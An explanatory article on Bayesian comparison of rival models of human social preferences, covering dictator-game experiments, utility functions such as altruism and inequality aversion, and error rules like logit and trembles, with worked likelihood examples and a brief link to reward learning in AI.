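# Bayesian comparison of rival models of human preferences from choice data

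## Choice data and what a model of preferences contains

Bayesian comparison of preference models is a statistical method for inferring what people value from what they choose. An analyst proposes several rival explanations of the same choices, such as that the chooser cares only about her own money or that she also cares about someone else's, and calculates how probable each explanation makes those choices. Economists and psychologists apply the method to experiments in which people divide real money. AI researchers use much of the same mathematics to build systems that learn from human choices.

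Suppose a woman in a laboratory repeatedly chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one round, she can take $10 and leave him $2, or take $9 and leave him $8. In another, she can take $10 and leave him $2, or they can have $6 each. She usually, but not always, takes the larger sum for herself. Perhaps she is selfish but makes mistakes, such as misreading the screen or pressing the wrong key out of boredom. Or perhaps she cares a little about the stranger, enough to give up $1 so that he gains $6, but not enough to give up $4 so that he gains $4.

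The amount the stranger stood to gain is more useful for telling a careless selfish person from a careful, mildly generous one, because it should affect how often a generous person gives but not how often a selfish person slips. Counting the exceptions can't settle the question, since both people can make the same number of them. Knowing that the exceptions were cheap doesn't help much either, because anyone who makes mistakes will probably make more of them when a mistake costs $1 than when it costs $4.

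### Choice data and the dictator game

Choice data record which option a person took from each set on offer, but not the person's reasons. For the woman above, each row holds five numbers: her payoff and the stranger's in each of the two divisions, and a 1 or a 0 for which division she took.

Her task is a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a second person who has no say. *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) describes an early two-option version. In it, 161 psychology students at Cornell University divided $20 with an anonymous classmate, either as $18 and $2 or as $10 each, after being told that eight randomly drawn pairs would receive the money. In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so a selfish person may offer a fair split out of fear.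 As Kahneman and colleagues pointed out, the dictator game removes that motive by giving the recipient no way to refuse.

Each of those students divided the $20 once, and one choice per person is far too little to distinguish a mistake from a preference. In later experiments, each person chooses many times. Bland's *Representative agent and participant-specific models*, a chapter of an online textbook on Bayesian methods for economic experiments, uses data that Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk published in 2019, in which 174 people each made 78 choices between two divisions. In some of these choices the chooser gets less than the other person under both divisions, in some she gets more under both, and in the rest her choice determines who gets more. The chooser's own payoffs in the two divisions differ by 0 to 380 units. The choices where her payoffs are equal are informative because a person who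 cares only about her own payoff has no reason to prefer either division and should pick each with equal probability.

### The three parts of a model

A model of preferences that choice data can test has three parts: a utility function, an error rule and a prior.

The utility function is a formula that gives each option a number for how much the chooser values it. If her preferences are self-interested, meaning that they depend only on her own payoff, the number can be that payoff. If they are other-regarding, meaning that they also depend on what others receive, the simplest formula adds the stranger's payoff multiplied by a weight, γ (gamma). At γ = 0 her preferences are self-interested, and at γ = 0.25 she values a dollar for the stranger as much as 25 cents for herself.

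A utility function on its own implies that a person always takes the option with the higher utility, so a single exception in 78 choices would refute it. An error rule allows for exceptions by turning the utilities into choice probabilities. Bland argues for including one because people are fallible and because it would be "heroic" to assume that the formula captures exactly what they are doing. If the formula is incomplete, an "error" may reflect something the person cares about that the analyst left out, rather than a mistake. Under the logit rule, the most common error rule, the option with the higher utility becomes more likely to be chosen as its advantage grows. The precision parameter, λ (lambda), sets how fast this probability rises. At λ = 0 choices are random, and at high λ the person almost always takes the option with the higher utility.

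The prior assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown parameters, here γ and λ, before the analyst sees the data. Bland, in *Considerations for choosing a prior*, shows how to build one for the dictator game. His formula puts the weight on the chooser's own payoff, but it can easily be rewritten in terms of γ. He allows a 1% chance that someone values the other person's money above her own (γ above 1) and a 20% chance that she is close to purely selfish (γ below about 0.05). These two requirements determine the whole prior for γ, which has its midpoint at about 0.14.

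A prior for the precision parameter, λ, is harder to choose because its units are hard to interpret. Bland therefore looks at the behaviour that each value of λ implies for the payoffs in the experiment, where differences run into the hundreds. Every decision is effectively a coin flip when λ is below 0.0001 and effectively certain when it is above 1, so he puts 99% of the prior probability between those values.

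Making the prior as spread out as possible doesn't avoid these problems, because a vague prior isn't neutral. When Bland widens the prior on the weight in his formula, the probability piles up at the two ends. This makes it very likely that the person cares almost solely about her own money or almost solely about the other person's, which hardly anyone who runs these experiments believes.

### The likelihood of three choices

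The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed choices at one fixed setting of its parameters. The analyst calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. Here are three rounds for the woman in the laboratory, with her payoff written first, utility measured in dollars and λ set to 1.

| Options (hers / stranger's) | She took | Probability if γ = 0 | Probability if γ = 0.25 |
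| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 / $2 or $9 / $8 | $9 / $8 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| $10 / $2 or $6 / $6 | $10 / $2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| $8 / $3 or $6 / $5 | $8 / $3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| All three (the likelihood) | | 0.23 | 0.48 |

In the top row, a selfish person loses a dollar of utility by taking $9, and the logit rule gives that choice a probability of 0.27. Under mild concern (γ = 0.25), the same division is worth 9 + 0.25 × 8 = 11, against 10.5 for the alternative. That advantage is small, so the probability of choosing the $9 division is only 0.62. The choices in the other two rows are slightly more probable under selfishness. The product of the three probabilities is about twice as large under mild concern as under selfishness.

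Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the choices are independent of one another once the parameters are fixed. That assumption fails if a woman gives in one round to make up for being stingy in the round before, or if her feelings about the stranger change halfway through. The product also shrinks quickly as choices accumulate. Coin-flipping gives any particular record of 78 choices a probability of about 3 in 10²⁴, so software adds logarithms instead. The product is informative only as a ratio between two models. The 0.48 in the table is the probability of the choices given mild concern, not the probability that she is mildly concerned.

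### Changing one part changes the model

The table compares two utility functions and holds the error rule fixed. If the error rule is instead that she takes the worse option one time in ten, however much is at stake, the likelihood becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.08, under selfishness and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, under mild concern. The same three choices now favour concern by nine to one, compared with two to one under the logit rule. The ratio changes because the logit rule makes a $1 mistake more likely than a $4 mistake, while the constant rule makes them equally likely. An analyst who reports only that "the other-regarding model won" omits the error rule, which here changed the strength of the evidence more than fourfold.

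The prior matters in the same way. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, if the analyst's prior puts nearly all its weight close to γ = 1, she expects the person choosing to value the stranger's money about as much as his own. In the second and third rounds both divisions add up to the same total, so a person with γ = 1 would be indifferent and choose at random. The likelihood at γ = 1 is 0.25, hardly better than selfishness. The hypothesis that the person cares about the stranger therefore gives the choices a probability of about 0.48 or about 0.25, depending on how much caring the analyst expected. The likelihood of selfishness also depends on λ. It is 0.24 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 3. Bayesian comparison deals with this by averaging each model's likelihood over its prior, which gives one number per model, the marginal likelihood.

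So if the question is about utility functions, it makes sense to keep the rest of each model as similar as possible. Bland does this in *Model evaluation*, which compares a selfish model, a model with γ and a model of dislike for inequality. All three use the logit rule and the same prior on λ. The extra parameters still need their own priors, whatever the design.

### Where the parts came from

The three parts have separate histories. The error rule began in psychology, where Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s that the felt strength of a stimulus varies from moment to moment, so a person comparing two stimuli will sometimes rank them one way and sometimes the other. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Economists applied the idea to utility and called it random utility.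 Daniel McFadden, who made it practical, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. The Nobel Prize's biographical page, *Daniel L. McFadden*, dates his method, conditional logit analysis, to the 1970s and mentions that it helped predict how many people would use public transport. A commuter choosing between a car and a train poses the same statistical problem as a woman choosing between two divisions of money.

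The other-regarding utility functions are more recent. Since the 1980s, ultimatum and dictator experiments had produced choices that were hard to explain with a purely selfish utility function, and between about 1999 and 2002 economists published several functions meant to replace it. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model (1999), people dislike having less than others and separately dislike having more. In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model (2000), they care about their share of the total payoff. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) gave more weight to the size of the total and to the payoff of whoever had least. These models describe what people value, and fitting them to choice data still required an error rule from the other tradition.

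Bayesian comparison of hypotheses goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who in the 1930s worked out how to test a hypothesis that fixes a parameter at one value against one that leaves it free. The hypothesis that people are selfish fixes γ at 0. Jeffreys's method can produce evidence in favour of such a hypothesis, whereas an ordinary significance test can only reject it or fail to reject it. The choice of priors is still contentious and has its own literature. *Some guidance for the choice of priors for Bayesian structural models* (Bland, 2025) addresses it for economic experiments.

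### Who needs the answer

For economists the dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Kahneman and colleagues described an "as-if" position under which economists keep the selfish model until someone shows that a more complicated one predicts better, however implausible selfishness may be as psychology. Model comparison is a way to test whether a more complicated model does predict better. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts outside the laboratory. Clearer instructions should make the woman's exceptions rarer if they are slips, but may make them more regular if they come from concern for the stranger.

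Psychologists are also interested in this inference because people make it whenever they judge someone's motives. In *Preference Learning in Repeated Dictator Games* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants watched another person's allocation decisions and predicted what that person would do next. The paper models this learning as Bayesian updating about traits such as altruism, envy and guilt. The utility function and the prior are then part of a theory of how the observer thinks, as well as tools for the analyst.

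Designers of AI systems have to commit to an answer in advance. Many systems learn from people's choices, such as which of two replies a person preferred. The designer fits a reward function to these choices, which is AI researchers' term for the utility function they assume an agent pursues. The fit also needs an error rule, usually the logit. Suppose a system learned from the woman's record and then chose on her behalf. It should take the $10 every time if she is selfish and sometimes slips, but take the $9 and leave the stranger $8 if she is mildly generous.

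## The rival utility functions, from selfish to other-regarding

If a person's choices depend on someone else's money, her utility function could take several forms. She may want the other person to have more, want the two of them to have the same, or want to help whoever is worst off. Economists have written a formula for each. In the formulas below, x is the chooser's own payoff and y is the other person's.

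Selfishness is U = x and linear altruism is U = x + γy. The selfish model is the special case where γ is zero, so linear altruism at its best-fitting γ fits the choices at least as well. Linear altruism assumes that a dollar for the stranger is worth the same to her whether he is richer or poorer than she is, an assumption most of its rivals drop.

### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, start from the chooser's own payoff and subtract a penalty for any gap between the two people:

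U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Only one penalty applies at a time. If she is behind, she loses α for each dollar of the gap, and if she is ahead, she loses β. A purely selfish person has α and β both equal to zero. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. At β = 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible, so they keep β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to take $1.25 from a person who is ahead of her.

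They also assume that β is at least zero and no larger than α, meaning that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Stanley and colleagues, however, estimated that β was larger than α in their participants.

Suppose the woman from the laboratory chooses between (10, 2), which is $10 for her and $2 for the stranger, and (8, 8). Linear altruism with γ = 0.5 values these options at 11 and 12, and inequality aversion with β = 0.4 values them at 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 and 8, so both models favour (8, 8). Under the logit rule with λ = 1, they give (8, 8) probabilities of 0.73 and 0.77. If she takes it, that is evidence against selfishness, but it hardly helps to decide between the other two models.

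A choice between (8, 8) and (8, 14) separates the models. An altruist with γ = 0.5 values the options at 12 and 15 and picks the second. Someone with any α above zero picks the first; at α = 0.5, the values are 8 and 5. A selfish person is indifferent because she gets $8 either way.

*ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000) replaces the gap with the chooser's share of the total. For a given payoff of her own, a chooser in a group of n people is happiest when her share is 1/n (Cox and Sadiraj, 2010, *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*). The model doesn't specify an exact formula, but a simple version for two people is U = x − b(x/(x + y) − ½)², where b is the strength of the concern for relative standing. A chooser with b = 30 picks (8, 8) in both of the choices above, as she would under inequality aversion.

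The two models can predict different choices when there are three people. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, asked 24 students to choose between 575 units for each person and a split that gave the chooser 600 and the other two 900 and 300. The chooser gets one third of the total either way, so a person who cares only about her own payoff and her share of the total should take the extra 25 units. But 54% of the students chose 575 for everyone. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which averages the gaps over the other people, a chooser prefers the equal split whenever α + β is above 1/6.

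### One formula for four kinds of preference

Charness and Rabin's own function for two people is a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight on the other person's payoff that can change when the chooser falls behind. In the notation used here:

When she is ahead: U = (1 − β)x + βy

When she is behind: U = (1 + α)x − αy

These two lines are Fehr and Schmidt's formula rearranged. But Charness and Rabin allow α and β to be negative, so the same two parameters can describe very different kinds of people.

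| Preferences | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead (β) | Weight on the other's payoff when behind (−α) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Below 0 | Further below 0 |
| Difference-averse | Between 0 and 1 | Below 0 |
| Welfare-minded | Between 0 and 1 | Above 0, but smaller than when ahead |

A competitive person always wants the other person to have less. A welfare-minded person always wants the other person to have more, and gives that person's payoff more weight when that person is the poorer of the two. Linear altruism is the case in which the weight is the same whether the other person is poorer or richer. Dividing x + γy by 1 + γ gives a weighted average with a weight of γ/(1 + γ) on the other person's payoff, so γ = 0.5 corresponds to a weight of one third. The division doesn't change which option is better, and a larger λ offsets the smaller utilities.

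This makes it hard to measure altruism and inequality aversion together. Adding γy to Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives it three parameters, but with two people they still reduce to one weight when ahead and one when behind, so many combinations of γ, α and β imply exactly the same choices. Stanley and colleagues, who searched 526 candidate functions, include altruism, envy and guilt in one formula, but they also raise the payoffs and the gaps to a power. If that power isn't 1, the terms are no longer interchangeable.

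### Totals, minimums and the price of giving

Welfare-minded preferences can also be built from two concerns, one for the total and one for whoever has least. Economists call the first efficiency and the second maximin. In 2004 Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel argued that these two concerns, together with self-interest, explained most choices in simple distribution experiments. Charness and Rabin's version for any number of people is:

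U = (1 − w)x + w[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total]

Here w is the weight on the social good and δ is the share of that weight given to the worst-off person. For two people, δ = 0 gives x + wy, which is linear altruism with γ = w. When δ = 1, the chooser cares about the other person only if the chooser has the higher payoff, which is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α = 0 and β = w.

Cox and Sadiraj tested the formula's distinct predictions for larger groups. They asked 32 people to choose among three ways of dividing $60 among four people, with the chooser always receiving $15. Under the formula, only the lowest payoff should have mattered, because the total and the chooser's payoff were fixed. One division gave the others $9, $10 and $26, and another gave them $8, $17 and $20. The formula predicts the first, but 6% chose it and 88% chose the second. In a separate test with 33 people, where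 the chooser's payoff and the lowest payoff were fixed, only 15% chose the division with the highest total. Charness and Rabin had conceded that a model would be more realistic if people cared about the whole distribution, with more weight on those who have less.

A function with curvature does this. Andreoni and Miller's constant elasticity form, with γ in place of their share parameter, is:

U = (xʳ + γyʳ)^(1/r), with r no greater than 1

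The exponent r determines how willingly the chooser trades one person's money against the other's. The function reduces to linear altruism at r = 1 and to selfishness at γ = 0. As r falls towards minus infinity, the function comes to depend only on the smaller payoff. The name comes from how giving responds to its price. If it becomes 1% more expensive to give the other person a dollar, the ratio of that person's payoff to the chooser's falls by about 1/(1 − r) percent, whatever the ratio was before.

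Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested for such preferences in *Giving According to GARP* by varying the price of giving. Their 176 students divided tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people, so that a point for the other person cost between a quarter of a point and four points. About 23% kept everything at every price (γ = 0), 14% always equalised the payoffs (r → −∞), and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them (r = 1, γ = 1). The formula can describe all three groups, but not someone who pays to make another person poorer, because utility never falls when y rises. When one group of students could shrink both payoffs, 23% of them showed such preferences.

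### The Kantian term

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) proposed a different kind of motive. Their chooser asks what she would earn if the other person acted as she does. Her utility is:

U = (1 − κ) × what she earns given what the other does + κ × what she would earn if both did as she does

At κ (kappa) = 0 she is selfish, and at κ = 1 she considers only the hypothetical case. In a dictator game where a coin flip decides who divides the money, this motive can't be told apart from altruism. If both people would choose the division (x, y), she would get x half the time and y half the time. Without the terms that her choice doesn't affect, her utility is ½x + κ½y, which is linear altruism with γ = κ.

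The two motives differ when the other person also makes a decision. Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect. Both get $6 if they both cooperate and $4 if they both defect, and a lone cooperator gets $0 while the defector gets $7. If one player expects the other to defect, cooperating would lower her payoff by $4 and raise his by $3, so an altruist cooperates only if γ is above 4/3. A Kantian cooperates if κ is above 2/3, because her utility is 6κ from cooperating and 4 from defecting.

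### Why dividing a fixed sum confounds the motives

In the classic dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed total T, so y is T − x. Linear altruism then becomes (1 − γ)x + γT. While the chooser keeps at least half, inequality aversion becomes (1 − 2β)x + βT. The last term in each is the same for every division, so it doesn't affect the choice. The remaining term is 0.2x both for an altruist with γ = 0.8 and for an inequality-averse person with β = 0.4. Their choice probabilities are therefore identical, and no number of such choices would separate them. As Stanley and colleagues point out, this happens because every dollar given also narrows the gap when the total is fixed.

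The models differ on whether anyone would give away more than half. An altruist with γ above 1 would give everything, whereas a person with β above 0.5 would stop at an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt report that hardly anyone gives more than half. But their formula implies that people in this game give either half or nothing, and in one experiment they cite, about 60% gave something in between. To account for this, they suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap.

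Fixed totals also make it hard to tell generosity from error. Under the logit rule, the choice probabilities depend on λ and γ only through λ(1 − γ), so a mildly generous person with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 chooses like a selfish person with λ = 0.5. Changing the total from round to round doesn't help if both options in a round still add up to the same amount.

### How Charness and Rabin's games separate them

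Charness and Rabin found related problems in the evidence for inequality aversion. In the ultimatum game, a person who rejects a low offer makes the payoffs more equal, but she also punishes someone who treated her badly. In the usual games, anyone who made an efficient sacrifice to help another player also reduced inequality. A model of inequality aversion could therefore fit those games well even if the players wanted to punish bad treatment or help others efficiently.

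They therefore designed games in which the motives favor different choices. In total, 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions in 29 games. These are some of the two-person dictator games, with the chooser's payoff first.

| Options (chooser / other) | What the second option does | Share taking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 / 400 or 400 / 750 | Helps the other for free, but leaves the chooser behind | 69% |
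| 400 / 400 or 375 / 750 | Does so at a small cost | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 200 / 800 or 0 / 0 | Removes the gap by destroying both payoffs | 0% |
| 700 / 200 or 600 / 600 | Costs 100, gives 400, ends level | 73% |
| 600 / 300 or 500 / 700 | Costs 100, gives 400, ends behind | 33% |

The top row is nearly the same as choosing between (8, 8) and (8, 14). About a third of the choosers refused to let the other person get ahead even though it cost them nothing, so some people seem to dislike being behind (or are competitive). In the second row, about half paid to fall behind, which a positive α can explain only as an error. Cox and Sadiraj found a similar result in a game where both people started with $10 and the experimenters tripled whatever the chooser sent. Nineteen of the 30 choosers sent money, although every dollar they sent put them further behind.

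The last two rows are hard to explain with linear altruism. In both, the sacrifice costs the chooser 100 and gives the other person 400, so the utility difference is 400γ − 100 and the rates of sacrifice should be equal. The observed rates were 73% and 33%, though the groups were small and in different cities, with 22 people in Berkeley and 36 in Barcelona.

Charness and Rabin then counted how many choices each kind of preference could explain at some setting of its parameters. In the dictator games, welfare-minded preferences could explain 97% of choices, difference aversion 75% and selfishness 68%. This count favours models that allow almost any choice. Among the choices where a model allowed only one option, welfare-minded preferences explained 87%, difference aversion 46% and selfishness 64%, so difference aversion fell below selfishness.

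They also fitted the nested formulas with a logit rule to 903 choices, assuming everyone had the same preferences. The score is the log-likelihood at the best parameters, so closer to zero is better. Selfishness scored −593.4 and linear altruism −574.5, with a γ of about 0.27. Allowing separate weights for being ahead and behind raised the score to −527.7. The estimated weight on the other person's payoff was 0.42 when ahead and close to zero when behind, and fixing the weight when behind at zero lowered the score by only 0.2.

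Charness and Rabin acknowledge that this result depends on which games were in the experiment, and they don't claim to have disproved inequality aversion. Fehr and Schmidt's model needs only a minority of people to be averse to inequality. The average weight could be near zero if some people dislike being behind and others are happy to help someone richer.

### What these functions leave out

Apart from the Kantian one, all of these functions depend only on who ends up with what. In some of Charness and Rabin's games, another player moved first and could either accept 550 units each or let the chooser decide between 400 each and a split of 375 for the chooser and 750 for the first player. By turning down 550 each, the first player showed that he was after the 750. The share of choosers who gave up 25 units to let him have it was 48% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley in the dictator game, where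 he had made no such move, but only 7% and 18% here. The chooser's options had the same payoffs in both games, so no function of payoffs alone can explain the drop. Charness and Rabin add a third parameter that lowers the weight on the other person's payoff after he has misbehaved.

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2007), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, let that weight vary with the chooser's emotional state, so that it is positive when the chooser feels grateful and negative when the chooser feels resentful. Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left intentions out because the game theory needed to model them is much harder to apply. They argue that α and β can represent a reaction to bad intentions as well as a dislike of inequality. But an α estimated from rejected offers may partly measure anger, and may not carry over to situations where nobody has behaved badly.

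These utility functions also leave out reputation. A person may be generous because she expects to meet the same partner again. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes this from reciprocity, which people show even when they have nothing to gain later. Experimenters try to design their experiments to remove the reputation motive. Cox and Sadiraj's participants collected their money from numbered mailboxes, so neither the other participants nor the experimenters could tell who had given what.

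Norms are harder to remove, because people can infer what is acceptable from the options they are given. Cox and Sadiraj describe an experiment by John List in which some dictators could take money from the other person as well as give it. With this option, the median choice moved from giving to taking. None of the payoff functions above predicts this for a fixed sum, since a person whose best choice is to give should still give when taking is allowed.

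## The error parameter and inconsistent choices

Without an error rule, a single mispredicted choice refutes any of these utility functions. Revising the function doesn't help, because people sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) gave 300 students each of 48 choices five times, in random order, and their five answers didn't always agree. A utility function that depends only on the payoffs predicts the same answer all five times, unless the person is exactly indifferent.

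An analyst without an error rule can still count how many choices each formula gets right, as Charness and Rabin did. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, objected that such counts leave out any pattern in the choices that a theory gets wrong. When a study sorts people into types after only a couple of choices, a slip can also put someone in the wrong type, as Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) point out in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

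### Four error rules

The simplest rule is a constant tremble, such as the one-in-ten error rate in the earlier example. The person takes the option with the lower utility with a fixed probability ε (epsilon), however much worse it is, and the better option otherwise. Harless and Camerer used this rule to fit theories of choice between gambles. Carbone and Hey (1999) show in *Which Error Story is Best?* that if a formula gets n of N choices wrong, the best estimate of ε is n/N, and the fit depends only on the number of mistakes. The analyst therefore looks for the weights that produce the fewest mistakes, and a mistake that costs five cents counts as much as one that costs five dollars.

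Under the logit rule, the probability of taking option A over option B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U_A − U_B)))

This formula produced the probabilities for the woman's three rounds, in which a $1 mistake was far more likely than a $4 one.

The probit rule gives almost the same curve. John Hey and Chris Orme proposed in 1994 that people measure the difference in value between two options with some random error, and choose according to what they measure. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma), then:

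P(A) = Φ((U_A − U_B)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves nearly coincide when λ is about 1.7/σ. The logit makes very expensive mistakes somewhat more likely, but otherwise it rarely matters which of the two an analyst picks.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1995) put the randomness in the preferences instead. Under their rule, the woman always takes the option she currently prefers, but her γ varies from moment to moment. P(A) is the probability that her current γ makes her prefer A. An altruist is indifferent between (10, 2) and (8, 8) at γ = 1/3, so she takes (10, 2) whenever her γ is below that. Her choice can vary only if her preference between the options depends on γ. She would never take (8, 2) over (10, 2), because the stranger gets $2 either way.

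People do occasionally make choices like that. In some of Witzig's rounds, the students could either give the other person between €6.55 and €18.52 or "take" €0 for themselves, which left both with nothing. They took the €0 in 1% of these choices, which no positive γ can explain. The share was 3% among students who had to do addition to find out the payments, which suggests that many of the €0 choices were slips rather than spite. Analysts who use random preferences therefore usually add a small tremble.

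### Why one weight has to be fixed

Suppose the utility function has a weight on each payoff, so that U = ax + by. Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on the products λa and λb. Doubling both weights and halving λ leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of choice data can determine all three numbers. Analysts therefore fix one of them. In the formula for linear altruism, a is 1 and b is γ.

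Other normalisations are just as good, but the estimates have to be converted. Witzig makes the two weights add up to one. He estimates a weight of 0.316 on the other person's payment, which leaves 0.684 for the chooser's own, so γ is 0.316/0.684, or 0.46. The precision λ also depends on the units of payment. A λ of 0.2 with payments measured in dollars is the same as 0.002 with payments measured in cents. The λ values of two experiments can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same currency and the same normalisation.

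Fixing a weight causes a problem when an analyst compares people. If one person's choices respond twice as sharply to money as another's, she may care twice as much about money, or her choices may be half as noisy. An analyst who sets a = 1 for both people will attribute the whole difference to λ.

### The same 60% from selfishness and from altruism

A careless selfish person and a careful altruist could both choose (10, 2) over (8, 8) 60% of the time. The selfish person gains $2 of utility from (10, 2), and the logit rule gives 60% if her λ is 0.20. An altruist with γ = 0.27 gains only about $0.40, because she also values the $6 that the stranger loses, and the rule gives 60% if her λ is 1.

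These are two points on a curve. Any γ from zero up to just below 1/3 can produce the 60% if λ rises with it to keep λ(2 − 6γ) at about 0.41. Repeating the same choice a thousand times would measure the 60% more accurately but wouldn't narrow down γ at all.

A choice between (10, 2) and (8, 2) distinguishes the two people. The stranger's payoff is the same in both options, so γ drops out and both people gain $2 of utility from taking (10, 2). The selfish chooser is as careless as before, so she still takes it only 60% of the time, while the altruist takes it 88% of the time. The table also includes a more expensive mistake, choosing (4, 2), and two other error rules.

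| Explanation | Takes (10, 2) over (8, 8) | Over (8, 2) | Over (4, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, constant tremble of 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selfish, logit with λ = 0.20 | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| Altruistic (γ = 0.27), logit with λ = 1 | 60% | 88% | Over 99% |
| γ varies and is below 1/3 60% of the time | 60% | 100% | 100% |

So the extra choices test the error rule as well as the utility function. Under the constant tremble, an altruist with γ = 0.27 has the same row as the selfish chooser, because both prefer (10, 2) in every column. An analyst who assumed that rule would learn only that γ is below 1/3 from these three choices.

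The choice between (10, 2) and (8, 2) isolates λ only if linear altruism is the right kind of concern. A person who dislikes being ahead also minds the bigger gap in (10, 2). With β = 0.21 and λ = 1.27, she produces the same 60% and 88% as the altruist, and the same rate in the last column. From these rates the analyst can rule out logit selfishness, but needs other choices, such as (8, 8) against (8, 14), to find out what kind of concern she has.

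### Which rule fits people's mistakes

Carbone and Hey compared the constant tremble with Hey and Orme's normal noise, using Hey and Orme's data. Hey and Orme had asked 80 people 100 questions about which of two gambles they preferred, then repeated the questions several days later. Carbone and Hey fitted nine theories of risky choice to each person's answers under each error rule, with a penalty for extra parameters.

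The constant tremble generally did better, but the results varied a lot from person to person. For two of the first four people, every theory fitted better with the tremble than any theory did with normal noise. For another of the four, eight of the nine top-ranked models used normal noise. The tremble is also harder to fit, because its likelihood changes in steps as the weights change, and Carbone and Hey's search algorithm wasn't guaranteed to find the best weights. If it missed some, their results understate how well the tremble does.

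They conclude that looking for one best error rule for everybody is misleading, and suggest that the way people make mistakes depends on how they work out the answer. If so, comparing two utility functions under a single error rule may unfairly favor one of them. *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008) compares five error models and suggests that the error model may matter far more than the theory of preferences for predicting choices between gambles.

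Wilcox also examines whether the amount of noise should depend on the options. The simple logit assumes the same noise in every choice, which Wilcox (2015) calls "context-free". When the utility function is curved, this assumption can wrongly predict that a more cautious person will choose a safe option less often than a bolder person. Suppose two people choose between a sure $22 and an even chance of $10 or $40. The bolder one has utility ln x and the more cautious one has utility −1/(2x²), where x is the money received. Both prefer the sure $22, but its advantage in utility is 0.095 for the bolder person and only 0.0016 for the cautious one, whose utility function produces much smaller numbers. If λ is 20 for both, the logit predicts that the bolder person takes the sure money 87% of the time and the cautious person 51% of the time.

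Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposes a remedy called contextual utility, which divides the difference in utility by the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes on offer. In the example, the advantages become 0.07 for the bolder person and 0.35 for the cautious one, so the cautious person is now more likely to take the sure money. In one data set, Wilcox found that this rule explained choices at least as well as the alternatives and predicted them especially well. The problem it addresses can also arise with utility functions for giving that raise payoffs to a power, such as Stanley and colleagues'.

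### Noise in reading the numbers

The rules so far describe how often people err without explaining why. Witzig's experiment traces some of the errors to the way people perceive numbers. In each of 240 rounds, a student chose between an amount for themselves and an amount for another person, and whoever they didn't choose got nothing. Half of the students saw plain amounts, such as 4.66, and the other half saw each amount as a sum, such as 1.14 + 3.52.

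Witzig assigned the students to the two groups at random, so there is no reason to think that one group cared more about other people. But the students who saw sums responded less to changes in the payments, and they kept the money in 42.9% of choices, compared with 45.2% for those who saw plain amounts. An analyst who estimates γ from the point where each group was evenly split would get 0.47 with plain amounts and 0.53 with sums, and could mistake the effect of harder arithmetic for greater generosity.

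The likely explanation is that when an amount is hard to read, people rely on what they expect, and in this task they expected their own payment to be smaller. To test this, Witzig gave the same students the same numbers without anyone else's money at stake, and asked whether A (previously their own payment) was larger than half of B (previously the other person's). The students with sums were wrong in 7.7% of rounds, against 3.0% for the others. They also chose A less often, just as they had kept the money less often. So perception probably accounts for much of the apparent generosity.

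Witzig's model assumes that a person compares the ratio of the two payments with her γ. In its simplest version, the probability that she keeps the money is:

P(keep) = Φ((ln(own payment / other's payment) − ln γ)/ν)

where ν (nu) is the amount of noise. The full model splits the noise in two, one part in how she reads the payments and one in her sense of her own γ, and lets the perceived ratio drift towards the ratio she expects. Witzig compared this model with simpler versions and with a standard logit, in which she compares her own payment with γ times the other person's by subtraction. The score estimates how well each model would predict new choices, and closer to zero is better.

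| Model | Predictive score |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | −14,927 |
| No noise in the sense of γ | −14,930 |
| Expected ratio fixed at 1 | −14,932 |
| No noise in reading the payments | −14,936 |
| Standard logit on payoff differences | −15,656 |

The full model beats the standard logit by 729 points, but the version with a single source of noise already beats it by 720. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from replacing differences with ratios, not from the more elaborate theory of perception. If both payments triple, the logit implies that mistakes become much rarer, whereas the ratio model implies no change. The payments to the other person in this experiment varied almost threefold, which was enough to distinguish the two models. The ratio model isn't exactly right either, since students kept the money somewhat more often at higher stakes.

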